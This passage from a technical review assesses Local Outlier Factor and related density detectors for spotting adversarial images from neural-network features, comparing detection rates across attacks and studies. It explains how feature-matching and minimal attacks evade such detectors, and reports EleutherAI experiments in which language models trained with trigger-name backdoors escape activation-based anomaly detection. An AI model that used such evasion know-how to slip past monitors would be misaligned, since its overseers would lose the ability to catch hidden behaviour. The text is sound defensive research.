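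In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how the difference between the features of a clean image and its altered version grows from each layer to the next. They divided the squared distance between the two sets of features by the number of features, then compared the result with the same quantity one layer earlier. The growth caused by random crops, horizontal flips and random noise set the normal limit for each step. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at some step, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the sum of all the growth factors, so most of the amplification happened at one step.

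This is good evidence that attacks grow in an unusual way, but it makes the second premise look a little stronger than it is. Crops and flips change many pixels substantially, so they start with a large distance and have less room to grow than a faint perturbation. Some images from the Carlini-Wagner attack and from AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, never exceeded the limit at any layer. Yun and colleagues also made this measurement by comparing each attacked image with its original. A detector has only the image it receives, so LOF can detect whether the features are in an unusual place but cannot measure how far they have moved.

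### Where the features land

Suppose an attack moves an image from the dense cluster in the example to the sparse one. The table gives the image's LOF score at several points along the way.

| Where the attack stops | LOF |
|---|---|
| 1.5, inside the dense cluster | 0.67 |
| 6, just outside it | 2.33 |
| 51.5, midway between the clusters | 17.8 |
| 90, approaching the sparse cluster | 1.33 |
| 105, inside the sparse cluster | 1.00 |

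The score peaks when an image's features lie in the gap between classes, then falls back to that of a normal image as they reach the clean images of another class. A strong attack such as PGD moves the features a long way towards those clean images, so the attacked image may score as normal. A minimal attack such as DeepFool leaves the features near the boundary between classes, but it may hardly have moved them if the original image was already close to the boundary. The boundary may not be empty either, since clean images that are hard to classify also lie there.

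Wójcik and colleagues found support for the premise that attacked features leave the clean region. As they increased the size of the perturbation, the reconstruction error of their autoencoders changed more than the length of the compressed code. The error indicates how far an image is from the region of clean data, and the code length indicates where it lies within that region. FGSM images left the clean region in early layers, but images from DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD stayed inside it for several layers, and only the last layers separated them well from clean images.

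LOF can miss a shift that an autoencoder detects. Suppose that clean features lie close to a curved surface and that an image's neighbours on that surface are each 10 away. If an attack moves the image a distance of 2 at right angles to the surface, the reconstruction error may rise sharply, because clean images lie almost exactly on the surface. The distance to the neighbours rises only to $\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2} \approx 10.2$, so the LOF score rises by about 2%. The same effect makes pixel LOF insensitive, and it disappears only if the shift is large compared with the gaps between clean images.

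Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, describe an attack as a shift away from the average features of the true class and towards those of a wrong one. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) plotted the features of clean and attacked images with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two. In deep layers, the attacked images appeared within the wrong classes. t-SNE distorts densities, so the plot cannot show whether the attacked images were packed as closely as the clean images around them.

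Su and colleagues measured the movement more exactly. They kept training networks long after the networks classified every training image correctly. In such networks, the features of each class gather tightly around the class average, and the averages spread out evenly, about 96 degrees apart for ten classes, an arrangement called neural collapse. They then attacked the training images with PGD at a budget of 8/255 and grouped them by their new, wrong labels. Each group's average features pointed in nearly the same direction as the average for clean images of the class it was mistaken for. They call this "cluster leaping".

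The attacked images still differed from the clean ones in two ways that could help LOF. Their group average vectors varied in length, while the clean averages had nearly equal lengths, and the attacked images were more scattered. A group's average can lie close to the centre of a cluster even if most of the group's members lie outside it.

Only some versions of LOF would detect the difference in length. Suppose the clean features of a class all have a length of about 10 and lie within 0.5 of one another. If an attacked image's feature vector has exactly the same direction but a length of 14, it is about 4 away from them, eight times the largest clean gap. A detector that uses Euclidean distance would give the image a high score. The LOF_D method of Szyc and colleagues uses angles instead, and would treat the image as normal because the angle between the vectors is zero.

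In the early layers of the same networks, the attacked images clustered by true class as tightly as the clean ones. When Su and colleagues assigned each image to the nearest class average in an early layer, they labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, although the attack had reduced the full network's accuracy to zero. A pooled LOF score has little to detect in such a layer, and a class-conditional score has slightly more, because some of the features still match the true class rather than the predicted label.

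### Images that imitate another image's features

The attacks so far aim at a wrong label, and the features go wherever that takes them. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at the features themselves. They took a source image and a guide image from a different class, and searched for

$$\min_{x'} \|\phi(x') - \phi(g)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

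where $s$ is the source and $g$ the guide. The result looks like the source to a person, but its features at the chosen layer resemble those of the guide. In one illustration, a picture of a car has almost the same pattern of activations as a picture of a dog.

Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier similar to AlexNet, and a budget of 10/255. In CaffeNet's last hidden layer, which has 4,096 features, the attack reduced the average distance between source and guide to 12% of its original value. In the second convolutional layer, much closer to the pixels, it reduced the distance only to 66%. The attack's objective did not include the labels, but in a test with 100 random pairs, the network gave 95 of the altered images the guide's label and none the source's.

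Sabour and colleagues then checked whether the altered features were unusual compared with the features around them. When the guide was excluded as a neighbour, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of cases on CaffeNet, and in up to 91% on five other networks. When they ranked the images in each class by average distance to their three nearest neighbours, the median gap between the altered image and its guide was about six percentile points on CaffeNet. Both tests use the same distances as LOF, so an altered image would usually get a score similar to the guide's, which is low if the guide is an ordinary image.

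Two further tests gave the same result. In the first, Sabour and colleagues fitted a flat Gaussian model to clean images near the guide and calculated the likelihood of the altered image under that model. In the second, they compared the directions from the guide to nearby clean images with the directions from the altered image to nearby clean images. For a point far outside a cluster, these directions fall in a narrow range because all of its neighbours are on one side. In both tests the altered images resembled ordinary members of the neighbourhood, and Sabour and colleagues concluded that these images "are not outliers per se".

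The same tests also give some support to the third premise. Sabour and colleagues ran them on images made with the older method of Szegedy and colleagues, which aims only for a wrong label. Those images were not close to their nearest neighbours, and the Gaussian model fitted them poorly. FGSM images differed from clean ones in a similar way. So an attack on the label alone may well produce unusual features, but an attacker can avoid this by choosing a different objective. The attacker needs the classifier's weights and must choose a layer, but doesn't need to know the detector's k, threshold or reference set. A class-conditional score would not help detect these images either, because their label usually matches the guide's class too.

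The weakness does not seem to result from bad training. Networks with random weights had nearly the same weakness, with the distance in the last hidden layer falling to 12% of its original value for one kind of random weights and 26% for another. The simple linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues cannot explain the weakness either. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, the resulting images stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide.

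The method was less reliable on small images. With LeNet, an early network for reading digits, it succeeded on some images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For others, Sabour and colleagues had to allow such large perturbations that traces of the guide became visible. This may be because the attacker has fewer input values to adjust for each feature. CaffeNet's input has about 38 values for each feature in its last hidden layer, while a CIFAR-10 image has six for each feature in a layer of 512. Many LOF experiments use small images, so their results may not carry over to larger photographs, where an attacker can match features more easily.

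### When a sparse position still gets a low score

Even if an attack leaves an image's features far from those of most clean images, the fourth premise can still fail if the nearest clean images are themselves far apart. The image at 133 in the example scores only 1.1 for this reason.

Neural collapse causes a different problem. Su and colleagues confirmed that it occurs on training images and not on test images. If the reference set consists of training images the network has learned perfectly, its features may be packed much more tightly than those of any new image, clean or attacked. For example, if the average reachability distance within a cluster of reference features is 0.1, and new clean images lie about 1 away from that cluster and attacked images about 1.5, the clean images score around 10 and the attacked ones around 15. Both look like extreme outliers, so the threshold has to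 be above 10 to let the clean images through. Detection depends on how much the two sets of scores overlap. A reference set of clean images that the network did not train on would avoid this mismatch, but those images could not be used for training.

### Density depends on the representation

There is a more basic objection to the idea that an adversarial image is one in a sparse region. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that the density at a point depends on the coordinates that describe it. If an invertible function $f$ turns $x$ into $z = f(x)$, the densities are related by

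$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|}.$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ expands the space around $x$. The density falls where $f$ pushes points apart and rises where it pulls them together.

For example, let $x$ lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, so large values are more common. The table compares two points in three coordinate systems that contain the same information.

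| Coordinate | Density at $x = 0.1$ | Density at $x = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x^4$ | 50 | 0.62 |

A detector that flags low density would choose the first point in the first system and the second point in the third. In the second system, it could not distinguish them. Le Lan and Dinh show that this can happen in any number of dimensions. Under weak conditions, some invertible function makes the density equal everywhere, and others give each point any density one likes. Unlimited data doesn't help, because the problem remains even with a perfect density estimate. Low density alone therefore cannot define an anomaly. The user also needs a reason to believe that a particular representation spreads out the points that should count as anomalies.

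LOF avoids part of this problem because stretching a whole neighbourhood evenly does not change the score. But a finite reference set leaves gaps between clean images, and a representation can stretch or shrink the space in those gaps without moving the clean images. In the example, the image at 6 scores 2.33. A continuous, increasing function could leave all eight clean points in place and move 6 to 4, which lowers the score to 1.33. Another could move it to 9, which raises the score to 4.33. The clean images score exactly 1 in all three cases, so nobody could tell from clean data which representation was best at exposing the attack.

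The objection applies to pixels as much as to hidden features, because pixels are only one of many ways to describe a picture. The advantage of hidden features is that training arranges them to separate the classes, so distances between them help predict what the classifier will do. But ordinary training uses only clean images and their labels, and nothing in it pushes altered images into empty regions. Hidden layers can also discard information, unlike the invertible functions of Le Lan and Dinh. If a layer gives an attacked image and a clean image identical features, no detector that uses only that layer can tell them apart. The feature-matching images of Sabour and colleagues come close to this case.

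## Detection rates of LOF on hidden features when the attacker ignores the detector

An attack may move an image's features into a gap between clean images, where LOF gives a high score, or among the clean images of another class, where LOF gives a low score. We can't tell from geometry alone which happens more often. In 2023, Walkowiak and colleagues tested LOF on images from six attacks that ignored the detector. LOF detected one attack almost perfectly and did little better than chance on another.

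### Six attacks on one classifier

Walkowiak and colleagues attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They generated 1,000 adversarial images with each attack and compared them with an equal number of clean test images. They usually made sure the classifier was more than 95% confident in the wrong label. They ran LOF on the output of the last convolutional layer, averaged over the image grid, with training images as the reference set. They repeated the comparison ten times with different samples of images and averaged the results.

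The table gives the AUROC in per cent for LOF and three other scores. Nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance use the same kind of hidden features as LOF. Softmax confidence, also known as maximum softmax probability, is the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen label. It needs no reference set, and low values count as suspicious.

| Attack | LOF | Nearest-neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence |
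|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.2 | 96.7 | 86.2 | 0.8 |
| Square | 76.7 | 80.2 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
| FGSM | 70.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 63.5 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 80.8 |
| DeepFool | 60.2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 79.8 |
| OnePixel | 55.4 | 65.2 | 61.2 | 75.5 |

LOF's standard deviation over the ten repeats was at most 1.5 points, so the choice of images explains little of the difference between attacks. The network and the attacks' settings stayed the same across repeats, and changing either could matter more. The paper does not state the perturbation budgets.

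For these attacks, Walkowiak and colleagues reported only the AUROC and not the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. The detection rate can be estimated if one assumes that, after some rescaling, the scores of clean and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width. At a false positive rate of 5%, the estimate is

$$\text{detection rate} \approx \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}) - 1.645\big),$$

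where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and 1.645 is the value with 5% of the curve above it.

The same paper reports both the AUROC and the detection rate of LOF on images from unfamiliar datasets, so we can check the formula against its results. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, LOF had an AUROC of 95.8% with the ResNet. The formula predicts a detection rate of 79%, and the measured rate was 79.8%. On CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was 82.6%, it predicts 38%, and the measured rate was 36.5%. The formula is less accurate for some other networks. For VGG16 on SVHN, the prediction is about 11 percentage points too high.

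Applied to the attacks, the formula gives these estimates for LOF:

| Attack | Estimated detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|
| PGD | 91% |
| Square | 27% |
| FGSM | 19% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 12% |
| DeepFool | 10% |
| OnePixel | 7% |

A detector that flagged 5% of all images at random would catch 5% of attacks, so LOF adds very little against the last three.

Walkowiak and colleagues concluded that LOF, Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence are "not suitable for defense against adversarial attacks", and that nearest-neighbour distance works in practice only for PGD. They reported consistent results for the other networks they tried. LOF is more often used to flag pictures of unfamiliar things, and it was much better at that. Its AUROC was 82.6% on CIFAR-100 and lower on every attack except PGD.

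LOF's correction for local density also brought little benefit. Plain nearest-neighbour distance did better on five of the six attacks, by 1 to 10 points. LOF did better on PGD, by 1.5 points.

The paper also tested the detector of Lee and colleagues, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers and learns their weights from sample attacks. It reached 92.2% on FGSM and 97.1% on PGD, but only 59.8% on Carlini-Wagner, 53.9% on OnePixel and 52.7% on DeepFool, so more layers and sample attacks were not enough by themselves. The paper's proposed ensemble, which combines LOF with other scores and features, did better than any single method on every attack.

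### Why confidence and LOF fail on different attacks

Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.8% on PGD, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. In more than 99% of pairs of one PGD image and one clean image, the classifier was more confident in its wrong label for the PGD image than in its label for the clean one. Treating high confidence as suspicious would give an AUROC of 99.2% on PGD, but only 19.2% on Carlini-Wagner and 20.2% on DeepFool, so the user would have to know which attack to expect.

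On the other attacks, the classifier's confidence mostly detected adversarial images better than LOF did. Its detection rate was 20 points higher on OnePixel and DeepFool, 17 higher on Carlini-Wagner and 3.5 higher on Square, but 2 lower on FGSM. Over these five attacks, confidence averaged 77.0% and LOF 65.3%. A user who expected minimal-perturbation attacks would therefore have done better using the classifier's confidence, which requires no extra computation, than running LOF on its hidden features.

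A plausible explanation is that the attacks go different distances past the decision boundary. If only two classes compete for an image, and the logit of the winner is higher by $g$, then the classifier's confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}.$$

At the boundary, $g$ is 0 and the confidence is 50%. A confidence of 95% requires a $g$ of only 2.9, while 99.99% requires 9.2. An image can therefore exceed 95% confidence and still be much closer to the boundary than a typical clean image. The results for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are consistent with this, since the clean image had higher confidence in about 80% of pairs.

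PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which widens the gap between the logits. Two images with the same features in the last hidden layer always get the same confidence. If PGD images get higher confidence than almost any clean test image, their features must lie where clean test images are rare. The attack has probably pushed these features through the wrong class's region and out the far side.

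LOF can detect an image that the attack pushes far beyond the clean images. In the earlier example, with a dense cluster of clean images at 0 to 3 and a sparse one at 100 to 130, an image that stops at 105 scores 1.00. If the attack pushes it on to 200, its two nearest neighbours are 70 and 80 away, and its score rises to 75/15 = 5.

The LOF in this test uses Euclidean distance, so it may also respond to the differences in feature length that Su and colleagues found among groups of PGD images.

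Walkowiak and colleagues did not measure how far the features moved, so this explanation is an interpretation. It fits the FGSM results reasonably well. FGSM takes one full-sized step without checking where the image lands, so some images may overshoot the boundary and others barely cross it, which is consistent with both scores being near 70%.

This explanation accounts for Square less well. Square stops once the label changes, as DeepFool does, yet LOF did 16 points better on Square than on DeepFool. Square's large coloured patches may disturb features that have little to do with the label. Raising the confidence parameter $\kappa$ of the Carlini-Wagner attack in steps would test the explanation directly. If it is right, softmax confidence should become a worse detector as $\kappa$ grows, and LOF should eventually become a better one.

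### Related detectors on larger networks

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 outlier detectors that, like LOF, work with a trained classifier without retraining it. The 16 included the three scores that Walkowiak and colleagues compared with LOF, but not LOF itself. The PGD budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC in per cent.

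| Images and network | Attack | Nearest-neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 69.2 | 84.5 | 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | DeepFool | 85.8 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 43.1 | 84.2 | 27.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | DeepFool | 63.1 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD | 55.7 | 99.95 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DeepFool | 58.1 | 49.2 | 60.8 |

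The reversal appears again on all three datasets, where Mahalanobis distance detected PGD better than DeepFool and softmax confidence detected DeepFool better than PGD. The contrast was sharpest on ImageNet, where 12 of the 16 detectors scored below 6% on PGD, so they rated the attacked photographs as more normal than almost all the clean ones. None of the 16 scored above 66% on DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 inadequate, although they credited two methods based on Mahalanobis distance with partial success.

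Nearest-neighbour distance, the method in this test most similar to LOF, was better on DeepFool than on PGD on all three datasets, whereas Walkowiak and colleagues had found it far better on PGD. On CIFAR-10, this may be because this version of PGD overshot less. Softmax confidence scored 43.6% on it, which means the classifier was only slightly more confident on PGD images than on clean ones.

That does not explain the result on ImageNet, where PGD made the classifier extremely confident and nearest-neighbour distance still reached only 55.7%. Sun and colleagues' version of the score leaves out the length of the feature vectors, which could hide an overshoot. But Walkowiak and colleagues cite the same method for their 96.7%, so leaving out length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. LOF's success on PGD with one small-image network is therefore weak evidence that it would detect PGD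 on ImageNet.

DeepFool also gave different results in the two studies. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 85.8% here but 67.3% in the earlier test. One likely cause is the 95% confidence level that Walkowiak and colleagues usually required. Ordinary DeepFool images stop just across the boundary, in the gap between classes, where a neighbour-based detector is most likely to catch them. Images that go a little further may already be among the clean images of the wrong class. If so, adversarial images are hardest to detect when they are about as far past the boundary as clean images are, and easier to detect when they are nearer or further. The networks and attack settings also differed, so the comparison cannot prove this.

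Lorenz and colleagues also measured detection at a false positive rate of 5%. Nearest-neighbour distance detected 61% of DeepFool images and 35% of PGD images on CIFAR-10, but only 13% of DeepFool images on ImageNet. It missed about four in ten DeepFool images on CIFAR-10 even though its AUROC there was almost 86%.

### Newer results with Mahalanobis distance

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, used Mahalanobis distance as a baseline on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Its detection accuracy, the share of all images it correctly classified as clean or adversarial, was 91.3% for PGD, 89.2% for Square, 73.8% for FGSM, 73.6% for Carlini-Wagner and 51.7% for a pixel-flipping attack based on OnePixel. Walkowiak and colleagues had found the same order for these attacks with both LOF and Mahalanobis distance, which suggests that the order depends more on the attacks than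 on the outlier score.

In the same experiments, accuracy was only 68.3% on Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own settings, and 68.9% on AutoAttack, which includes Auto-PGD. A detector that does well on basic PGD can therefore miss many images from a close variant. The overshoot explanation accounts for this only if the variants stop closer to the boundary, which the experiments did not measure.

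Detection also depended on the type of network. Kaul and colleagues compared the ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, a newer design that splits an image into patches and processes them together. On PGD, the F1 score of Mahalanobis distance (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) fell from 0.91 on the ResNet to 0.65 on the transformer. Its score on the transformer was between 0.65 and 0.67 for all six attacks. If half of the test images are adversarial, a detector that flags every image scores 0.67, so Mahalanobis distance may have given no useful information about attacks on the transformer.

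Some recent attacks also escaped detection on the ResNet. LOF's F1 score was 0.31 for AdvAD, a 2024 attack designed to be imperceptible. These figures come from a paper that proposes a rival detector, and researchers usually have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. The rival detector compares an image's neighbours among the hidden features with its neighbours among coarsely rounded pixels, and uses a trained classifier to decide. It was more than 95% accurate on 12 of the 13 attacks in the main test.

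A better model of the clean features does not necessarily help with minimal attacks. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed Mahalanobis distance with means and covariances that a few odd clean examples cannot distort. On CIFAR-10, this method detected FGSM and its repeated version, the basic iterative method, at least as well as earlier detectors. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than ordinary Mahalanobis distance against two minimal attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the covariances become unstable with many classes and dimensions.

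EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, ran LOF on the hidden features of language models but did not report LOF results on adversarial images, for which it concentrated on Mahalanobis distance. Its summary, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, describes detecting adversarial images with standard techniques as "relatively easy". But the full account, *MAD Research Update*, reports an AUROC of around 80% on an ordinary image classifier, depending on the layer, and no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist attacks. The account does not name the attack, so the 80% is hard to compare with the other results.

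The failure on the resistant classifier fits the geometric argument. Training against attacks usually makes a network's output less sensitive to small changes in the image. If the hidden features also become less sensitive, an attack that still succeeds may move them too little for a detector to flag the image. Adding this kind of detector to a resistant classifier may therefore help little.

### Sensor readings and text

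LOF has done well against some attacks on industrial data. In *DODEM*, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023) attacked models that estimate how long a machine will last before it fails, using a NASA dataset of simulated aircraft engines. Their LOF detector used statistics of the sensor readings, measures of chaotic behaviour and the output of a separate autoencoder, but not the hidden features of the attacked model. The test therefore supports LOF as a method but provides no evidence for using hidden features.

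LOF had an average F2 score of 89%, compared with 63% for a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. F2 gives more weight to the detection rate than to precision, so the result may look stronger than it is. If half of the samples were adversarial, a detector that flagged everything would score 83%. The three attacks were FGSM, a repeated version of it, and a repeated version with momentum. None of them searches for the smallest change that works, so the test does not show whether LOF would miss minimal attacks on sensor data as it does on images.

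EleutherAI tested detectors on the hidden features of a language model, but the aim was to detect unusual behaviour rather than adversarial perturbations. The group trained Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a question came with one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it came with another. The detectors received features from correct answers to easy questions, then had to flag cases where the model followed the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. LOF averaged an AUROC of 84.6% across the datasets, slightly below the 87.1% of Mahalanobis distance.

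As with images, the scores varied widely around the average. LOF scored 99.9% on addition and 99.3% on multiplication, but 51.3% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Attention heads are the components of the model that move information between words. When EleutherAI replaced the hidden features with estimates of how much each head affected the answer, LOF's score on that last task rose to 92.5%. The model therefore contained the signal, but LOF could not find it in the raw features.

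In *MAD Research Update 2*, EleutherAI trained a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, in the same way and got worse results, with detectors doing poorly on everything except arithmetic. To find out why, the group divided the squared distance between the average features of the two modes by the total variance of the features. This ratio was a very good predictor of how well Mahalanobis distance worked, and it was lower for Llama than for Mistral. Llama still followed the faulty rule when given the names that triggered it, so a model's behaviour can change clearly while its hidden features move too little for an outlier detector to find.

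## Direct comparisons of hidden features with pixels and image statistics

Most tests of LOF on adversarial images use only hidden features, so they do not show whether the detector would do just as well on the image itself, without needing the classifier. A direct comparison has to apply the same score to both, against the same attacks and at a similar false positive rate.

### One density score on two kinds of features

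The closest match is an experiment with ResNet-50 classifiers that computes the same density score on hidden units and on statistics of the raw image. The score is local reachability density (LRD), and low values are suspicious. It omits the last step of LOF, which compares a point's density with the density around its neighbours.

The missing step matters when some classes vary more than others. In the earlier example, with a dense cluster at 0 to 3 and a sparse one at 100 to 130, an ordinary clean image at 125 has an LRD of 1/15, or 0.07. An image at 6, just outside the dense cluster, has an LRD of 1/3.5, or 0.29. LRD therefore ranks the ordinary image as more suspicious, while LOF reverses the order. LRD was still more accurate than LOF in a side test on CIFAR-10, so omitting the step may not have hurt accuracy much there.

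This version of LRD divides each feature by its standard deviation, so that features with a wide range do not dominate the distances. It also combines the scores from many random subsets of the features. It uses k = 8 neighbours.

The hidden version uses ten units from the network's fourth and last block of layers, out of a random pool of up to 500. The image version uses ten statistics from BRISQUE, which Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik published in 2012 as a way to judge the quality of a photograph without seeing the original. BRISQUE first adjusts each pixel's brightness $I$ for its surroundings:

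$$\hat{I}(i,j) = \frac{I(i,j) - \mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j) + C},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the spread of brightness nearby and $C$ is a small constant. In undistorted photographs, the adjusted values follow a fairly regular bell-like curve, and noise, blur or compression changes its shape. BRISQUE fits such curves to the adjusted values and to products of neighbouring values, then records the parameters of the curves. It needs no classifier, so it belongs to the input space.

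The experiment did not include LRD on raw pixels. BRISQUE depends on how each pixel relates to its neighbours, so it is a stronger baseline for comparison with hidden features than pixel distances would be.

Both versions of the detector keep the ten features that change most under FGSM, measured in standard deviations. The detector therefore needs FGSM images in advance, which may give it an advantage against that attack.

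The three attacks had an $L_2$ budget of 5. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, this allows every value to shift by $5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.09$, or about 23/255, which is almost three times the common budget of 8/255. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner usually succeed with much smaller perturbations. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured average $L_2$ sizes of 0.23 for DeepFool and 0.16 for Carlini-Wagner on another CIFAR-10 network in *Nowhere to Hide*. The FGSM perturbations here were therefore probably more than 20 times as large as those of the other two attacks.

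### Hidden units against image statistics

The table gives detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. "Adversarial" training means half the training images carried FGSM perturbations. "Reverse" means reverse cross-entropy training, which trains a network to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. Its inventors designed it to make adversarial images easier to detect.

| Attack | Training | LRD on hidden units | LRD on image statistics |
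|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Ordinary | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| FGSM | Adversarial | 85.2 | 81.5 |
| FGSM | Reverse | 64.4 | 87.5 |
| DeepFool | Adversarial | 51.6 | 50.0 |
| DeepFool | Reverse | 77.5 | 49.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Adversarial | 52.0 | 50.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Reverse | 62.1 | 49.7 |

The test set pairs clean images with their attacked versions, so a detector that guesses scores 50%. The thresholds let at least 90% of clean images pass, so a detector with accuracy $A$ catches at most $2A - 0.9$ of the attacks. This limit is 65% for an accuracy of 77.5% and 34% for an accuracy of 62.1%. For an accuracy of 50% it is 10%, which is no better than flagging a tenth of all images at random.

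Neither kind of feature was better in every comparison. With reverse training, image statistics were 23 points better on FGSM and hidden units were 28 points better on DeepFool. A perturbation of size 5 changes the texture of the whole image, which BRISQUE can measure. With the much smaller perturbations of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the image statistics gave LRD no useful signal on any of the CIFAR-10 networks.

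Detection from hidden units worked on those two attacks only after reverse training. After adversarial training, it was almost as close to chance as detection from image statistics. On an ordinary network, LRD on hidden units reached only 54.6% against DeepFool, so there is little evidence that this score can detect minimal attacks using an unmodified classifier's features.

Results on MNIST and STL-10 follow the same pattern. With these datasets, the experiment includes 17 comparisons between the two versions under oblivious attacks. Hidden units did better by more than 12 points in five of them, all with DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner images and reverse training. Image statistics did better by a wide margin only in the FGSM case above. The other 11 differences were below 4 points. On STL-10, most results for both versions were close to 50%.

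Reverse training lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.2% to 88.5%, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it left the network with an accuracy of 3%. The benefit to LRD also depended on the network. With reverse training, LRD on hidden units scored 77.5% against DeepFool on ResNet-50 but only 54.6% on VGG-13. Kernel density combined with an uncertainty estimate scored 85.0% on VGG-13, so the hidden features did contain a signal that LRD missed.

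Some of the scores are lower because the attacked half of the test sets includes unaltered images that the network already mislabelled. After reverse training, the network mislabelled 11.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 94% on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

The second property affects FGSM on the ordinary network. For 50.5% of the images, the network was so confident that the gradient rounded to zero, leaving FGSM no direction to move in. The network still labelled 61.9% of the images correctly under attack. Many images counted as adversarial in the first row may therefore have been unaltered or harmless, and no detector scored above 72.5% in that row. No gradients vanished after reverse training, so the large lead of image statistics in the third row is more informative than their small lead in the first.

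### Whitening, feature squeezing and a trained classifier

Besides BRISQUE with a density score, the same experiment included three other detectors that start from the input image.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a detector based on whitening in 2017. It uses principal component analysis to order directions by how much clean images vary along them, from most to least. In photographs, the first directions mostly describe broad changes of brightness and colour, and the last describe fine pixel-to-pixel detail, which is slight in clean images. The detector computes an image's coefficients along the last directions and flags the image if the variance of those coefficients is unusually high.

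The second detector is a support vector machine that learns to separate clean from adversarial images by their BRISQUE statistics. Unlike LRD, it trains on examples of attacks.

Feature squeezing, from Xu, Evans and Qi, makes a simplified copy of the image by using fewer brightness levels or by smoothing it. It then compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the copy:

$$\text{score}(x) = \| F(x) - F(\text{squeeze}(x)) \|_1.$$

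Feature squeezing scores an image by how much the classifier's class probabilities change when the image is squeezed. A clean image should keep nearly the same probabilities. An image just across a decision boundary may return to its original class when the squeeze removes part of the perturbation, which gives a high score. Because the method alters the input but measures the classifier's output, it doesn't fit neatly with either the pixel methods or the hidden-feature methods.

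The table shows detection accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 images, with LRD on hidden units repeated for comparison.

| Attack | Training | LRD on hidden units | Whitening | Trained classifier | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Ordinary | 68.0 | 72.2 | 72.5 | 57.0 |
| FGSM | Adversarial | 85.2 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 75.7 |
| FGSM | Reverse | 64.4 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 63.6 |
| DeepFool | Adversarial | 51.6 | 66.3 | 50.2 | 89.0 |
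| DeepFool | Reverse | 77.5 | 53.3 | 50.1 | 75.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Adversarial | 52.0 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 74.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Reverse | 62.1 | 58.2 | 50.0 | 78.0 |

Against FGSM, whitening and the trained classifier beat LRD on hidden units in all three cases, and whitening did so without any sample attacks. A defender who expected only large, noisy perturbations would have had little reason to examine the hidden units.

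The trained classifier fell to chance on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, just as LRD did on the same kind of statistics. This suggests that the weakness lies in the statistics rather than the density score, unless the classifier was trained only on large perturbations. Whitening did better, so minimal attacks can sometimes be detected in the input. On adversarially trained networks, it scored 14.7 points higher than LRD on hidden units against DeepFool and 23.8 points higher against Carlini-Wagner. A minimal attack may have to change the image more to flip such a network's label, which could leave a clearer trace in the fine detail.

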